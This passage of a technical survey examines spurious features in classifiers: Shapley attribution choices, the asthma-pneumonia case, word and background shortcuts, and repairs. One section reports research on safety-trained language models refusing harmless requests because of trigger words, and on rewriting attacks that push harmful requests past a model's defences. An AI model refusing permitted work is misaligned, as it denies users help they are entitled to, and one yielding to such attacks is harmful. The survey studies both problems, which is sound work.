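They also tested the two approaches on recordings of human movement from smartphones. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four of the 561 features, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and compared the Shapley values with the model's known weights. The interventional values were closer to the right answer, which was defined as the weight times the feature's distance from its average. That is also the formula for the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiment shows mainly that conditional scores are a different quantity and adds little to the argument about which to prefer.

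The main argument for conditioning comes from information theory, which Covert and colleagues use to analyse methods that remove features. Someone who knows only that x₂ = 1 can predict the small model's output with certainty. In that sense x₂ carries as much information about the output as x₁ does, so equal scores are correct.

Interventional removal also has a practical drawback, because it runs the model on x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a combination that never occurs. This is harmless for a model that outputs x₁, but nobody knows what a deep network will do with an input unlike anything in its training data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes this as an important difference between the two methods. Sarpong and Commey say that Aas, Jullum and Løland rejected interventional removal for risk management on these grounds, because it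 can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

Conditioning avoids these inputs, but, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out, the investigator must first model how the features depend on one another. Looking up matching rows soon fails, since 20 yes/no columns allow over a million combinations and most tables have few rows for any one of them. Errors in the model of the data then cause errors in the explanation of the classifier.

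The same paper describes a disagreement about whether indirect influence should count. Some researchers want a score to reveal that an unused feature affects the output through its correlation with a used one. Others find it paradoxical to credit a feature when changing it can never change the output.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on what the investigator wants to know. Interventional scores describe the model, while conditional scores also describe the correlations in the data.

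One study trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people in a US health survey to predict whether they would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was in the survey but not in the model. Its interventional score was therefore zero, but its conditional score was not, because body mass index is correlated with features the model used. Including it among the features to explain also lowered the other features' scores.

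For a case where the model matters, they used records of issued loans and a logistic regression that predicted default. They changed up to ten of each borrower's features to their average values, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they ordered the features by interventional score. This was almost inevitable, since moving a feature to its average in such a model changes the log odds by exactly its interventional score. The example still fairly illustrates what an applicant needs, because changing a feature that the bank's model ignores will not help them get a loan.

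For a case where the data matter, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, sometimes including the gene that affects the response. Conditional scores spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. However, another kind of regression, which spreads weights over correlated genes, also did better than the lasso with interventional scores. It took seconds to fit, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

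Like the loan applicant, an investigator looking for shortcuts usually wants to know what the classifier would do if one feature, such as the hospital tag, changed and everything else stayed the same. Interventional removal is therefore the better choice, and Sarpong and Commey also call it the natural quantity for debugging. It creates unrealistic inputs, which is a good reason to confirm the result by editing complete, ordinary inputs.

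Conditional scores can also help detect when a model has indirect access to an excluded feature. For example, a lender might leave ethnicity out of a model that can still infer it from the postcode. As Chen and colleagues note, a conditional score for ethnicity could reveal this, although checking the correlations directly would be simpler. If the features are independent, the two methods give the same scores.

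### Asthma and the risk of death from pneumonia

The best-known example of mistaking a feature that a model uses for a reason comes from a project in the mid-1990s. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe how the project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

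A less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The team asked doctors about the rule at the next project meeting, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk for someone with pneumonia, so hospitals probably admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

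The rule was therefore accurate about the patients in the records, but dangerous to use for deciding whom to admit. A hospital that sent people with asthma home because of their low predicted risk would take away the treatment that had made the risk low. The project decided against the neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The team knew how to fix the asthma problem, but they worried that a network might have learned other such patterns that nobody could see.

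Some invented death rates show what perturbation would reveal here. Suppose that a hospital gives intensive care to every pneumonia patient with asthma and ordinary care to everyone else:

| | Death rate with intensive care | Death rate with ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 6% | 25% (never observed) |
| No asthma | 3% (never observed) | 11% |

The records contain only the 6% risk with asthma and the 11% risk without it, so a model trained on them predicts those two figures. If an investigator changes "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record, the predicted risk falls by 5 percentage points. This correctly describes the model, but for patients who get the same care, asthma raises the risk by 3 points in intensive care and by 14 points in ordinary care.

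More careful perturbation would not help. If the true figure in the top right cell were 8% instead of 25%, asthma would actually lower the risk under ordinary care, but the records, the trained model and every score computed from it would be the same. Changing the model's inputs cannot supply the missing figure because it concerns patients who do not appear in the data. A trial that gave some patients with asthma only ordinary care could supply it, but Caruana points out that collecting such data would be unethical.

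### What the score leaves out

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on data from 14,199 patients in the same project. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for a few pairs of features, so a doctor can look at each curve. It learned the asthma pattern again, but an expert could correct this by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it.

The model also associated chest pain and chronic lung disease with a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, but they wanted further investigation before removing the terms. This caution is reasonable because examining how the data came about may show that a surprising association is genuine.

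Two other curves depended on how the hospital kept its records. Most patients had a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, because the dataset used 0 when nobody had measured it or when staff assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients, probably because doctors rarely order the test for people who look healthy. Similarly, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that covers most healthy adults. An investigator who set either measurement to zero to remove it would instead be entering the code for a patient whose doctor had seen nothing to worry about. The model's predicted risk would really drop, but only someone who knew the coding could interpret the drop.

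The verdict on a feature also depends on how people will use the prediction. Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get, and with that care, patients with asthma are at lower risk. The same model, with the same weights and attribution scores, needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide on treatment.

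Asthma does not fit the usual definition of a spurious feature well, because it is meaningfully connected to the risk of death. The problem is that the model learned this connection under one treatment policy, and the hospital would use the prediction to change that policy. An investigator who asked only whether asthma was medically relevant would have approved the feature.

### Is every single-word correlation an artefact?

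In language, it is harder to say what the real process is. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a radical position. They argue that in a language-understanding task, any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Even "amazing" should not by itself indicate a positive film review, because a competent reader knows that it can appear after "not", in a joke or in a complaint. The meaning comes from how words combine. They call a task a competency problem if, for every feature xᵢ and every label y,

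p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels)

so that knowing about any one word leaves all the labels equally likely.

Real datasets depart from this, and Gardner and colleagues model the reason as a kind of rejection. Imagine someone who collects reviews from a perfectly balanced source but discards a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again. Among the reviews with "amazing" that remain, the share of positive ones is

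1 / (2 − r)

which is 0.5 if r is 0 and 0.67 if r is 0.5. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not bring the share back to 0.5. It only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

They detect it with a standard test,

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share of a label among n occurrences of the word, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. If a word goes with one of two labels 52% of the time, z is 0.4 after 100 occurrences and 8 after 40,000. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. They corrected for the 28,000 words in its vocabulary, which means that a word needs a z of about 5 to count. A very large number of words passed, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near".

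To test whether models had learned these correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single words in place of sentences. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points with another model. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the result may not show how a model treats these words in a full sentence.

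### Pizza, negation and the reply

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that correlations with single words are not all alike. Suppose that in a set of restaurant reviews, "amazing" correlates with positive labels, and so does "pizza", because the reviewers like pizza. It is easy to imagine other reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a criticism. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" also keeps the review positive, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes it negative.

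Eisenstein uses this second difference as a causal test. A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature never changes the label. He then shows with a small artificial language that a label can correlate with a feature to which it is invariant, and that changing a feature can change the label even when the two are uncorrelated.

In one version, reviews of pizza tend to be positive and reviews of sushi negative. The four combinations have these probabilities:

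| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.5, 75% of the pizza reviews are positive, although replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any review leaves its label unchanged. A classifier that learned this correlation would do badly in a town where people prefer sushi.

In another version, a quarter of the reviews say that the food was delicious, a quarter that it wasn't delicious, a quarter that it was disappointing and a quarter that it wasn't disappointing. Half of the reviews with "delicious" are positive, as are half of those with "wasn't", so no single word is correlated with the label and Gardner and colleagues' condition is met. But the verb and the adjective together still determine the label, and changing either one reverses it.

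The second version also shows how rarely the condition holds, since writers would have to negate exactly half of their statements in both positive and negative reviews. If they say "was delicious" more often than "wasn't disappointing", as people do, "delicious" becomes correlated with praise without anyone being biased. A larger grammar adds more such conditions. Nearly every word is therefore correlated with the label to some degree, and with enough data the statistical test will flag nearly all of them, without distinguishing a topic word like "pizza" from an opinion word like "delicious".

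Gardner and colleagues concede that using "amazing" is helpful if the aim is to classify film reviews accurately, and misleading only if the aim is to build or test a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. The disagreement is then largely about the task. Someone who runs a spam filter wants it to sort mail, and has no reason to object to "prize" because it is a single word. For this purpose, the test is a good way to list candidates, but Eisenstein's question about what would happen if the word changed is a better way to judge them.

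Whether changing a feature would change the label depends on which way causation runs. An annotator reads a review and then labels it, so the text determines the label. But if "spam" describes what the sender was trying to do, neither rewording "prize" nor rewording "regards" changes the label. For such cases, Eisenstein suggests asking instead whether changing the label would change the feature. A sender who gave up spam would have less reason to mention prizes, but would probably still sign off with "regards".

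Negation is a harder case. Researchers became alarmed about spurious correlations in language partly because "not" and "never" predict contradictions in collections of sentence pairs. But in Eisenstein's example, "wasn't" affects the label in the same way as "delicious", and neither correlation nor invariance gives a reason to treat one as a shortcut and the other as evidence. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that never affect the label, like an actor's name in a review, from those that affect it but don't determine it alone, like negation. It argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. A classifier that ignored "not" would misread many sentences, so the problem is relying on "not" without the words around it.

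Both sides need outside knowledge at some point. Nobody can write down a complete causal model of language, but partial ones are possible. In Eisenstein's example, the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who acted in the film. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) similarly describes an invariance test as changing a property that an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant to the label. The test can show whether the model responds to the property, but the analyst has to supply the belief that it shouldn't.

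### Water near a boat

The same question arises with backgrounds in photographs. Most boats are on water, so a person who sees a blurred shape on a lake will sensibly guess that it is a boat. Suppose a shape looks equally like a boat and a shed, boats and sheds are equally common, and 90% of boats but only 5% of sheds have water around them. Seeing water then raises the probability that the shape is a boat from 0.5 to about 0.95.

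A classifier should still be able to recognize a boat on a trailer. If the shape is clear enough to be 1,000 times as likely for a boat as for a shed, the missing water reduces the odds of a boat from 1,000 to about 105, which is still a probability of 0.99. Context is legitimate here because it affects the answer much less when the shape is clear than when it is unclear. A classifier that called everything on a lake a boat would be using the same feature badly. An investigator should therefore measure the effect of the water separately when the boat is clear, blurred and absent, since a single score for "water" would mix these cases.

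A typical convolutional network does not make this distinction by itself, because nothing in its design marks one region as the thing to classify. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) shows that the network's logit is a sum of contributions from the object and its surroundings, and that both enter the sum in the same way.

Experiments suggest that both the object and its background matter, though not equally. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), moving objects onto plain black, white or noisy backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. Six models given only backgrounds still predicted the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average. Some of the drop in accuracy could be missingness bias, since a plain black background is unusual.

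For a few classes, the surroundings nearly determine the classifier's answer. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found that the background still gave strong evidence for "bearskin", the tall fur hat, after the researchers covered the hat, apparently because of the military uniforms. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, tends to predict a locomotive or bullet train for any object on railway tracks. Guessing "train" is reasonable when only the tracks are visible, but not when something else is plainly standing on them.

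Whether context helps also depends on where the classifier is used. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) studied networks that identify vehicles in radar images. On one dataset, a network shown only the background identified the vehicle correctly in 75.6% of images from the scenes used in training, but in only 6.9% from new scenes, where chance is 2.5%. In the new scenes, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 points, to 30.8%. The networks had learned which vehicle stood in which field, but the ground around a military vehicle is not a lasting clue to its type.

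### Background importance in traffic sign recognition

Many studies treat a high score for the background as a sign of a faulty classifier. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, tested this assumption on traffic signs. They generated artificial pictures of 82 kinds of German sign. In one version, each sign stood where it usually would, with wildlife warnings in the countryside and warnings about children in town. In the other, the surroundings were random. They trained the same types of network on each version and used Kernel SHAP to calculate how much of the positive attribution fell on the sign itself. For ConvNeXt-Small, a modern convolutional network, and signs seen from the front, the results were:

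| Backgrounds in training | Share of positive attribution on the sign | Accuracy with typical backgrounds | Accuracy with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.659 | 99.88% | 99.83% |
| typical | 0.633 | 99.89% | 99.80% |

The network trained with typical backgrounds focused slightly more on them, a result that held in eight of the nine comparisons across three networks and three ranges of camera angle. The network also did slightly better on pictures with typical backgrounds and slightly worse on those with random ones. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that focusing on the background is not necessarily harmful, and that whether it is desirable depends on the system's purpose.

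The conclusion is sensible, but the benefit was tiny. With 49,200 test pictures, the gain in the table amounts to about five pictures and the loss to about fifteen. The signs were so easy to recognise that the networks could classify them with little help from context. The experiment would have been a better test of legitimate context if the signs had been dirty, distant or half hidden.

About a third of the positive attribution fell outside the sign even when the background was random and could not help classification. A network may need the edge of a sign to recognise its shape. When the researchers trained ConvNeXt-Small only on triangular signs, so that the outline no longer distinguished one class from another, the share of attribution on the sign rose from 0.583 to 0.657, a much larger change than the one from background correlation. Part of the rise could be because these networks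 had only 25 classes instead of 82. Either way, an investigator who saw a third of the attribution outside the sign and diagnosed a shortcut would have been wrong.

The backgrounds in this study also show that a feature can be useful on test data without being a good reason for a classification. A wildlife warning sign means the same in a city as in a forest, and a driver most needs to notice it where it is unexpected. A car's classifier can reasonably use typical surroundings to help classify a blurred sign, but they should not change how it classifies a clear one.

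### What each kind of evidence supports

To learn whether a feature is a reason for the label, an investigator has to study the process that produced the data. In the pneumonia project, this meant asking doctors how they treated people with asthma. For the spam filter, it might mean tracing where the training messages came from and finding that one bulk sender wrote most of the spam. Such a study can be done without the classifier, so it cannot replace tests of whether the classifier relies on the feature.

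| Evidence | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic from the data | Most training emails with "regards" are spam | The feature is correlated with the label in these data | Whether the classifier uses the feature, and whether the correlation holds elsewhere |
| Attribution score | "Regards" has a high score in hundreds of emails | The feature is worth testing; with interventional removal, the output changed when the method replaced it | Whether the effect occurs in realistic inputs; with conditional removal, whether the classifier uses the feature at all |
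| Counterfactual edit | Rewording "regards" lowers the probability of spam more than a control edit does | The classifier relies on the feature in inputs like these | Whether the feature is a proper ground for the label, and what changing it would do in the world |
| Study of the real process | Doctors explain that patients with asthma go straight to intensive care | Whether the feature is a reason for the label, given a particular use of the prediction | Whether a particular classifier relies on the feature |

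## Correcting the classifier and checking the correction

Suppose an investigator has confirmed that the spam filter relies on "regards" and has traced the word's link with spam to a single bulk sender. The owner can repair the filter in several ways, and the choice depends largely on the data and access they have.

| Repair | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strip the feature from every input | A reliable way to find the feature, in the training data and in use | The model switches to a related cue |
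| Collect or generate balancing examples | New data, or edits that keep the correct label, and retraining | The edits leave traces that the model can learn |
| Give rare groups more weight | A group label for every training example, and retraining | A large network memorises the rare examples |
| Retrain the last layer | Group labels for a balanced sample, and access to the network's internals | The lower layers do not separate the feature from the real evidence |
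| Penalise attribution to the feature | A way to mark the feature, access to gradients, and retraining | The score falls but the reliance remains |
| Withdraw the model from affected cases | A rule that recognises those cases, and someone else to handle them | The rule misses some cases |

### Choosing a repair

The most direct repair is to remove the spurious feature from the data. Crowd workers did this for the newsgroup classifier by removing words, and a hospital can crop its tag out of radiographs. The classifier's owner has to remove the feature from the training data as well as from new inputs. Blacking out the tag only on new scans would give the classifier images unlike any in its training data, and missingness bias could distort its output.

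Other repairs leave the feature in the data but break its link with the label. SPIRE did this by adding edited photographs. Reweighting does it without new examples. Suppose that the filter's training archive contains 1,000 emails:

| | With "regards" | Without "regards" |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 400 | 100 |
| Not spam | 100 | 400 |

Of the emails with "regards", 80% are spam. If each email in the two groups of 100 counts four times, the word no longer predicts the label. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) instead tracks each group's loss during training and gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

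Both methods require a group label for each training example. A short program can find the word "regards", but someone may have to look through thousands of radiographs for a hospital tag. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes ways to reduce this work, such as training a model on a few group labels to predict the rest, or clustering explanation heat maps and treating each cluster as a group. According to the survey, large networks may also memorise the examples that lack the shortcut instead of learning from them, which would reduce the effect of any extra weight on those examples.

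A customer who buys a classifier as a service usually cannot retrain it. The remaining options are to strip the feature from the input or withdraw the model from affected cases, for example by sending every email that contains "regards" to a second filter. Withdrawal is also a sensible first step while a slower repair is under way.

### Retraining the last layer

A deep classifier consists of an encoder, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which weights those numbers to score each class. The encoder may compute separate signals for "this comment is insulting" and "this comment mentions a religion". If so, changing the last layer can make the classifier rely less on the second signal without retraining the encoder.

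*UNMASK* does this with the patterns that passed its edit test. For each pattern, the program groups the training examples by label and by whether the pattern is present. With two labels, this gives four groups, like the four cells in the email table. The program then samples the groups down to equal size, which for the emails would mean 100 from each cell. It runs the unchanged encoder on the sampled examples and replaces the classifier's last layer with a new one, fitted to the encoder's outputs by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

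When there are several patterns, *UNMASK* builds a balanced sample for each and pools the samples. The pool is not exactly balanced for any one pattern, because in the sample balanced for "regards", "prize" may still appear mostly in spam.

For CivilComments, the paper measures accuracy in 16 groups, made up of toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identities, and reports the lowest. These are the results for BERT, averaged over three training runs. In the last four rows, only the method of finding the patterns differs:

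| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.97% | 92.59% |
| Ten words most associated with a label | 64.80% | 90.44% |
| Single words that passed the statistical checks | 68.19% | 90.51% |
| Language model, no checks | 65.10% | 89.71% |
| *UNMASK* | 71.84% | 90.99% |

The repair lowered the error rate in the worst group from about 41% to 28%, but average accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points. For RoBERTa, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.66% to 72.12%. An earlier study that used human labels for the identity groups reached 70.1% with BERT, so the automatic patterns seem to be an adequate substitute for human labels on this dataset.

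The BERT result uses the nine patterns that passed the stricter test, in which the edits removed one pattern and kept the others. Using all ten patterns gave 70.67%, which differs from that result by less than the variation between training runs. It is therefore uncertain whether the stricter test helped.

The same method failed on MNLI's sentence pairs. Retraining BERT's last layer lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set by 3.4 points and did not make the model more robust. *UNMASK* attributes the failure to the frozen encoder, because a new last layer cannot reweight syntactic patterns spread across three labels.

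Product of experts, which retrains the whole network, did better. It trains the main model alongside a small one that sees only the suspected patterns, so the main model gains little from learning what the small one already predicts. A version that also reweighted the groups raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test designed to expose reliance on words shared by the two sentences, and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points.

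### Fewer false alarms, more missed abuse

Product of experts did worse than last-layer retraining on CivilComments, with a worst-group accuracy of 65.96% for BERT. This rose to 69.34% when the small model used the ten insults most associated with toxicity instead of the mostly identity-based patterns from *UNMASK*.

The accuracies for the 16 groups show why. For all eight identities, the version based on *UNMASK*'s patterns was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones than the version based on insults. It raised fewer false alarms about people who mentioned their religion or sexuality, but it missed more of the abuse aimed at them. *UNMASK* interprets this as stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity.

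Whether that is an improvement depends on how moderators use the output. If people review every flagged comment, a false alarm takes some of their time, while a missed insult stays online. If the system deletes flagged comments automatically, false alarms silence the people the moderation is supposed to protect. A single accuracy figure for each identity would not show this tradeoff, because it counts false alarms and missed insults together.

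### Penalising attribution during training

An attribution score can also be part of the training objective. The usual method penalizes the model when a feature that someone has marked as irrelevant gets a high score. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, tried to remove the need for someone to mark the features.

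During training, their method scores each word by multiplying the gradient by the network's final internal representation of the word. This takes only one extra backward pass. The method flags the quarter of the words with the largest scores in each text and minimises

loss = classification loss + 0.1 · (mean of aᵢ² over the flagged words)

where aᵢ is the score of word i. An optional third term replaces the flagged words with a language model's suggestions and rewards the network for representing both versions alike.

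They trained RoBERTa on three collections of texts and tested it on a fourth, using film reviews, product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets in turn. Four existing methods for training on several sources served as baselines. Tweets were by far the hardest test. The gap below is the difference in F1 score between the training sources and the tweets, averaged over eight runs:

| Method | Gap | F1 score on tweets |
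|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.238 | 0.706 |
| Attribution-guided masking | 0.244 | 0.706 |
| Fish | 0.247 | 0.707 |
| Group DRO | 0.248 | 0.703 |
| DANN | 0.264 | 0.688 |

The first four methods are practically tied, and Harkare and colleagues say that their confidence intervals overlap. Ordinary RoBERTa had a gap of 0.271, but it is not a fair comparison because it learned from one source at a time. Flagging random words instead of the highest-scoring ones gave a gap of 0.261. If the runs are independent, the 0.017 advantage of flagging the highest-scoring words is about 1.9 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

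A more basic problem is that the method treats a high score as a sign that a word is spurious, without testing whether the word is a shortcut. In "The plot was terrible", the highest-scoring word is probably "terrible", and the penalty discourages the network from using it.

Harkare and colleagues show heat maps in which hashtags and slang have lower scores, as evidence that the network stopped relying on these words. But the heat maps use the same kind of score that training penalised, so they would probably look flatter even if the network still used the words in a way the score did not capture. A better test would be to reword the hashtags and slang and measure how much the output changes. The method is also untested on planted shortcuts, on tasks other than sentiment, and in languages other than English.

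They also compared a model's attribution scores on two kinds of text to try to predict which transfers would fail. Across 12 pairs of sources, the correlation between the change in scores and the gap was at most 0.21. An owner therefore still has to test a model on new texts to know how it will do on them.

### Finding words that trigger needless refusals

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, but it can also teach the model to refuse harmless ones that contain words such as "exploit". Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, look for these words by masking one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. They start with harmful requests that the model refuses, and score each token by

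score = | mean of [log p(refusal token with the input token masked) − log p(refusal token with the full request)] |

where the mean runs over the tokens of the model's refusal. This is leave-one-out with a mask token. They average the scores over three versions of the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's request.

Some high-scoring words, such as "bomb" in a request for bomb-making instructions, are good reasons to refuse, so the repair keeps the harmful requests in training. GPT-4o also writes harmless requests that contain the highest-scoring words, such as a question about defending a website against an attack, and training rewards the model for answering them. The model then has to use the rest of the text to learn which requests to refuse.

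The scores may also be too low for some words. The models in the study write out their reasoning before they answer, and the method keeps the original reasoning while it masks words in the request. If the reasoning repeats "exploit", masking the word in the request leaves another copy for the model to use.

Liu and colleagues also found that models were more likely to comply with harmful requests when the chat template was missing. To reduce this reliance, they train the model to give the same safe answer when its attention to the template is blocked. The baseline in this table is GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and "blocked" is the average over three sets of harmful requests:

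| Model | Training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests blocked with template | Harmful requests blocked without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | GRPO | 74.3% | 99.9% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | DeShortcut-Align | 31.0% | 97.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | GRPO | 42.3% | 99.5% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | DeShortcut-Align | 20.3% | 95.0% | 91.3% |
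| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 34.0% | 99.6% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | DeShortcut-Align | 18.7% | 98.3% | 92.9% |

The method roughly halved needless refusals on all three models and kept or slightly improved their scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. But with the template in place, a larger share of harmful requests got through, rising from 0.5% to 5.0% on the 14B model. The paper emphasises that the gap between the last two columns shrank, but on the 7B model it shrank only because the model blocked fewer requests with the template.

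Another experiment compared ways of choosing the words, using supervised training on the 7B model without the template repair. Needless refusals fell from 48.7% to 28.0% with the masking scores, 32.7% with attention weights, 34.3% with gradients and 35.3% with random words. About two thirds of the improvement with the masking scores therefore came from adding harmless requests, regardless of which words they were built around. The model also still blocked more harmful requests with the masking scores (85.9%) than with random words (80.2%).

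Liu and colleagues then tried three kinds of attack that rewrite a harmful request to get past a model's defences. The repaired 7B model blocked 97.7% of them on average, compared with 92.7% for the baseline, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it does not rely on secondary shortcuts. This result does not establish that, because a model that refused in response to some other superficial cue could also block the attacks. Running the edit test on harmless requests before and after the repair would be more informative.

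### When masking does harm

If a classifier relies on the background, removing the background from every image seems an obvious repair. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, tested this on eight image collections. They used an unsupervised method to separate the object from its background, blacked out the background, and dropped half of the image tokens to save computation. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in the worst group:

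| Collection | What distinguishes the groups | Original | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars | car type and surroundings | 22.8% | 40.3% |
| Waterbirds | bird type and background | 50.8% | 67.3% |
| CelebA | attribute and gender | 79.6% | 64.7% |
| MetaShifts | object and scene | 86.7% | 52.2% |
| ImageNet-9 | original or swapped background | 87.5% | 26.3% |
| OxfordPets | breed | 52.6% | 0% |
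| Caltech101 | object class | 22.2% | 0% |
| ImageNet-D | object class | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports relative effects ranging from a gain of 82.5% on UrbanCars to a loss of 100% on OxfordPets and Caltech101, though the averages in the table imply a gain of about 77% for UrbanCars. The losses of 100% mean that the masked system never recognised at least one breed or class. Neither of those two collections defines its groups by background, so the losses show the general damage from masking rather than a failed attempt to remove a known shortcut. Average accuracy across all eight collections fell from 79.9% to 48.2%.

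Where the study separated the two steps, worst-group accuracy with masking alone was 39.3% on UrbanCars, 66.5% on Waterbirds and 65.2% on CelebA. These figures are close to those for masking and dropping the tokens together, so dropping the tokens was not the main cause of these results.

The replacement value explains some of the harm. On CelebA, a greyscale fill turned a relative loss of 17.0% into a gain of 5.9%, but on ImageNet-9 it only reduced the loss from 63.2% to 50.4%. Masking can also remove useful context or part of the object.

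Zawish and Davy propose a check that needs no correct labels. It tests whether the background patches match a general description such as "a photo of a bird" better than the object's patches do, and recommends masking if so. The check correctly predicted the direction of masking's effect on seven of the eight collections, counting ImageNet-D, where accuracy was zero with or without the mask. On MetaShifts, following the check would have lowered accuracy by 34.5 points. An owner with even a modest labelled sample from each group can instead measure accuracy with and without the mask.

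### Substitution and uneven losses

Repairing a model can replace one shortcut with another. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show how this happens in linear regression when the model has more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and training tends to find the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

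Suppose that the only training example has one genuine feature and two spurious ones, all with a value of 1, and that the correct output is 2. The three weights must add up to 2, and their sum of squares is smallest when each is 2/3. If the owner deletes one spurious feature, the two remaining weights become 1 each, so the model relies 50% more on the other spurious feature. The same effect occurred in a network trained on photographs of celebrities, where removing hair colour as a cue made the network less robust to changes in whether the person wore earrings.

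In *DeShortcut-Align*, for example, Liu and colleagues corrected only the 7B model's reliance on trigger words. Needless refusals fell from 74.3% to 28.7%, but the share of harmful requests blocked without the template also fell, from 93.4% to 85.5%. With the template, it fell by only 1.5 points. They interpret this as the model shifting its reliance from trigger words to the template. Training on harmless requests may also have made the model more willing to comply in general, mainly affecting requests without the template, where its defences were already weaker.

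The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites evidence that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others, and notes that this problem is harder when some shortcuts are unknown.

Removing a spurious feature can also cost accuracy, even if the other features contain all the information needed to get the answer right. In another example from Khani and Liang, the correct output is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and the other two at 0, so s is 1 and the correct output is 2. With s available, the smallest weights that fit are 1 for z₁ and 1 for s. Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2. The predictions for two new people are:

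| Person | Correct output | Model with s | Model without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 1, z₃ = 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, z₃ = 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Training provided no information about z₂ or z₃. The spurious feature happens to supply the right weight for z₂ and the wrong one for z₃, so removing it harms the first person and helps the second. Khani and Liang prove that this can happen even with balanced data. If the spurious feature is unrelated to the correct output in both the training and the test data, removing it can still raise or lower the error, depending on the other features.

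In their experiments with neural networks, removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy, while the effect on individual groups ranged from a gain of 30% to a loss of 7%. They recovered the average accuracy by training the model that lacked the feature on additional, unlabelled data. Removing "regards" from the spam filter might therefore increase errors for some senders, even though the word was never a reason to call an email spam.

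### Checking the repair

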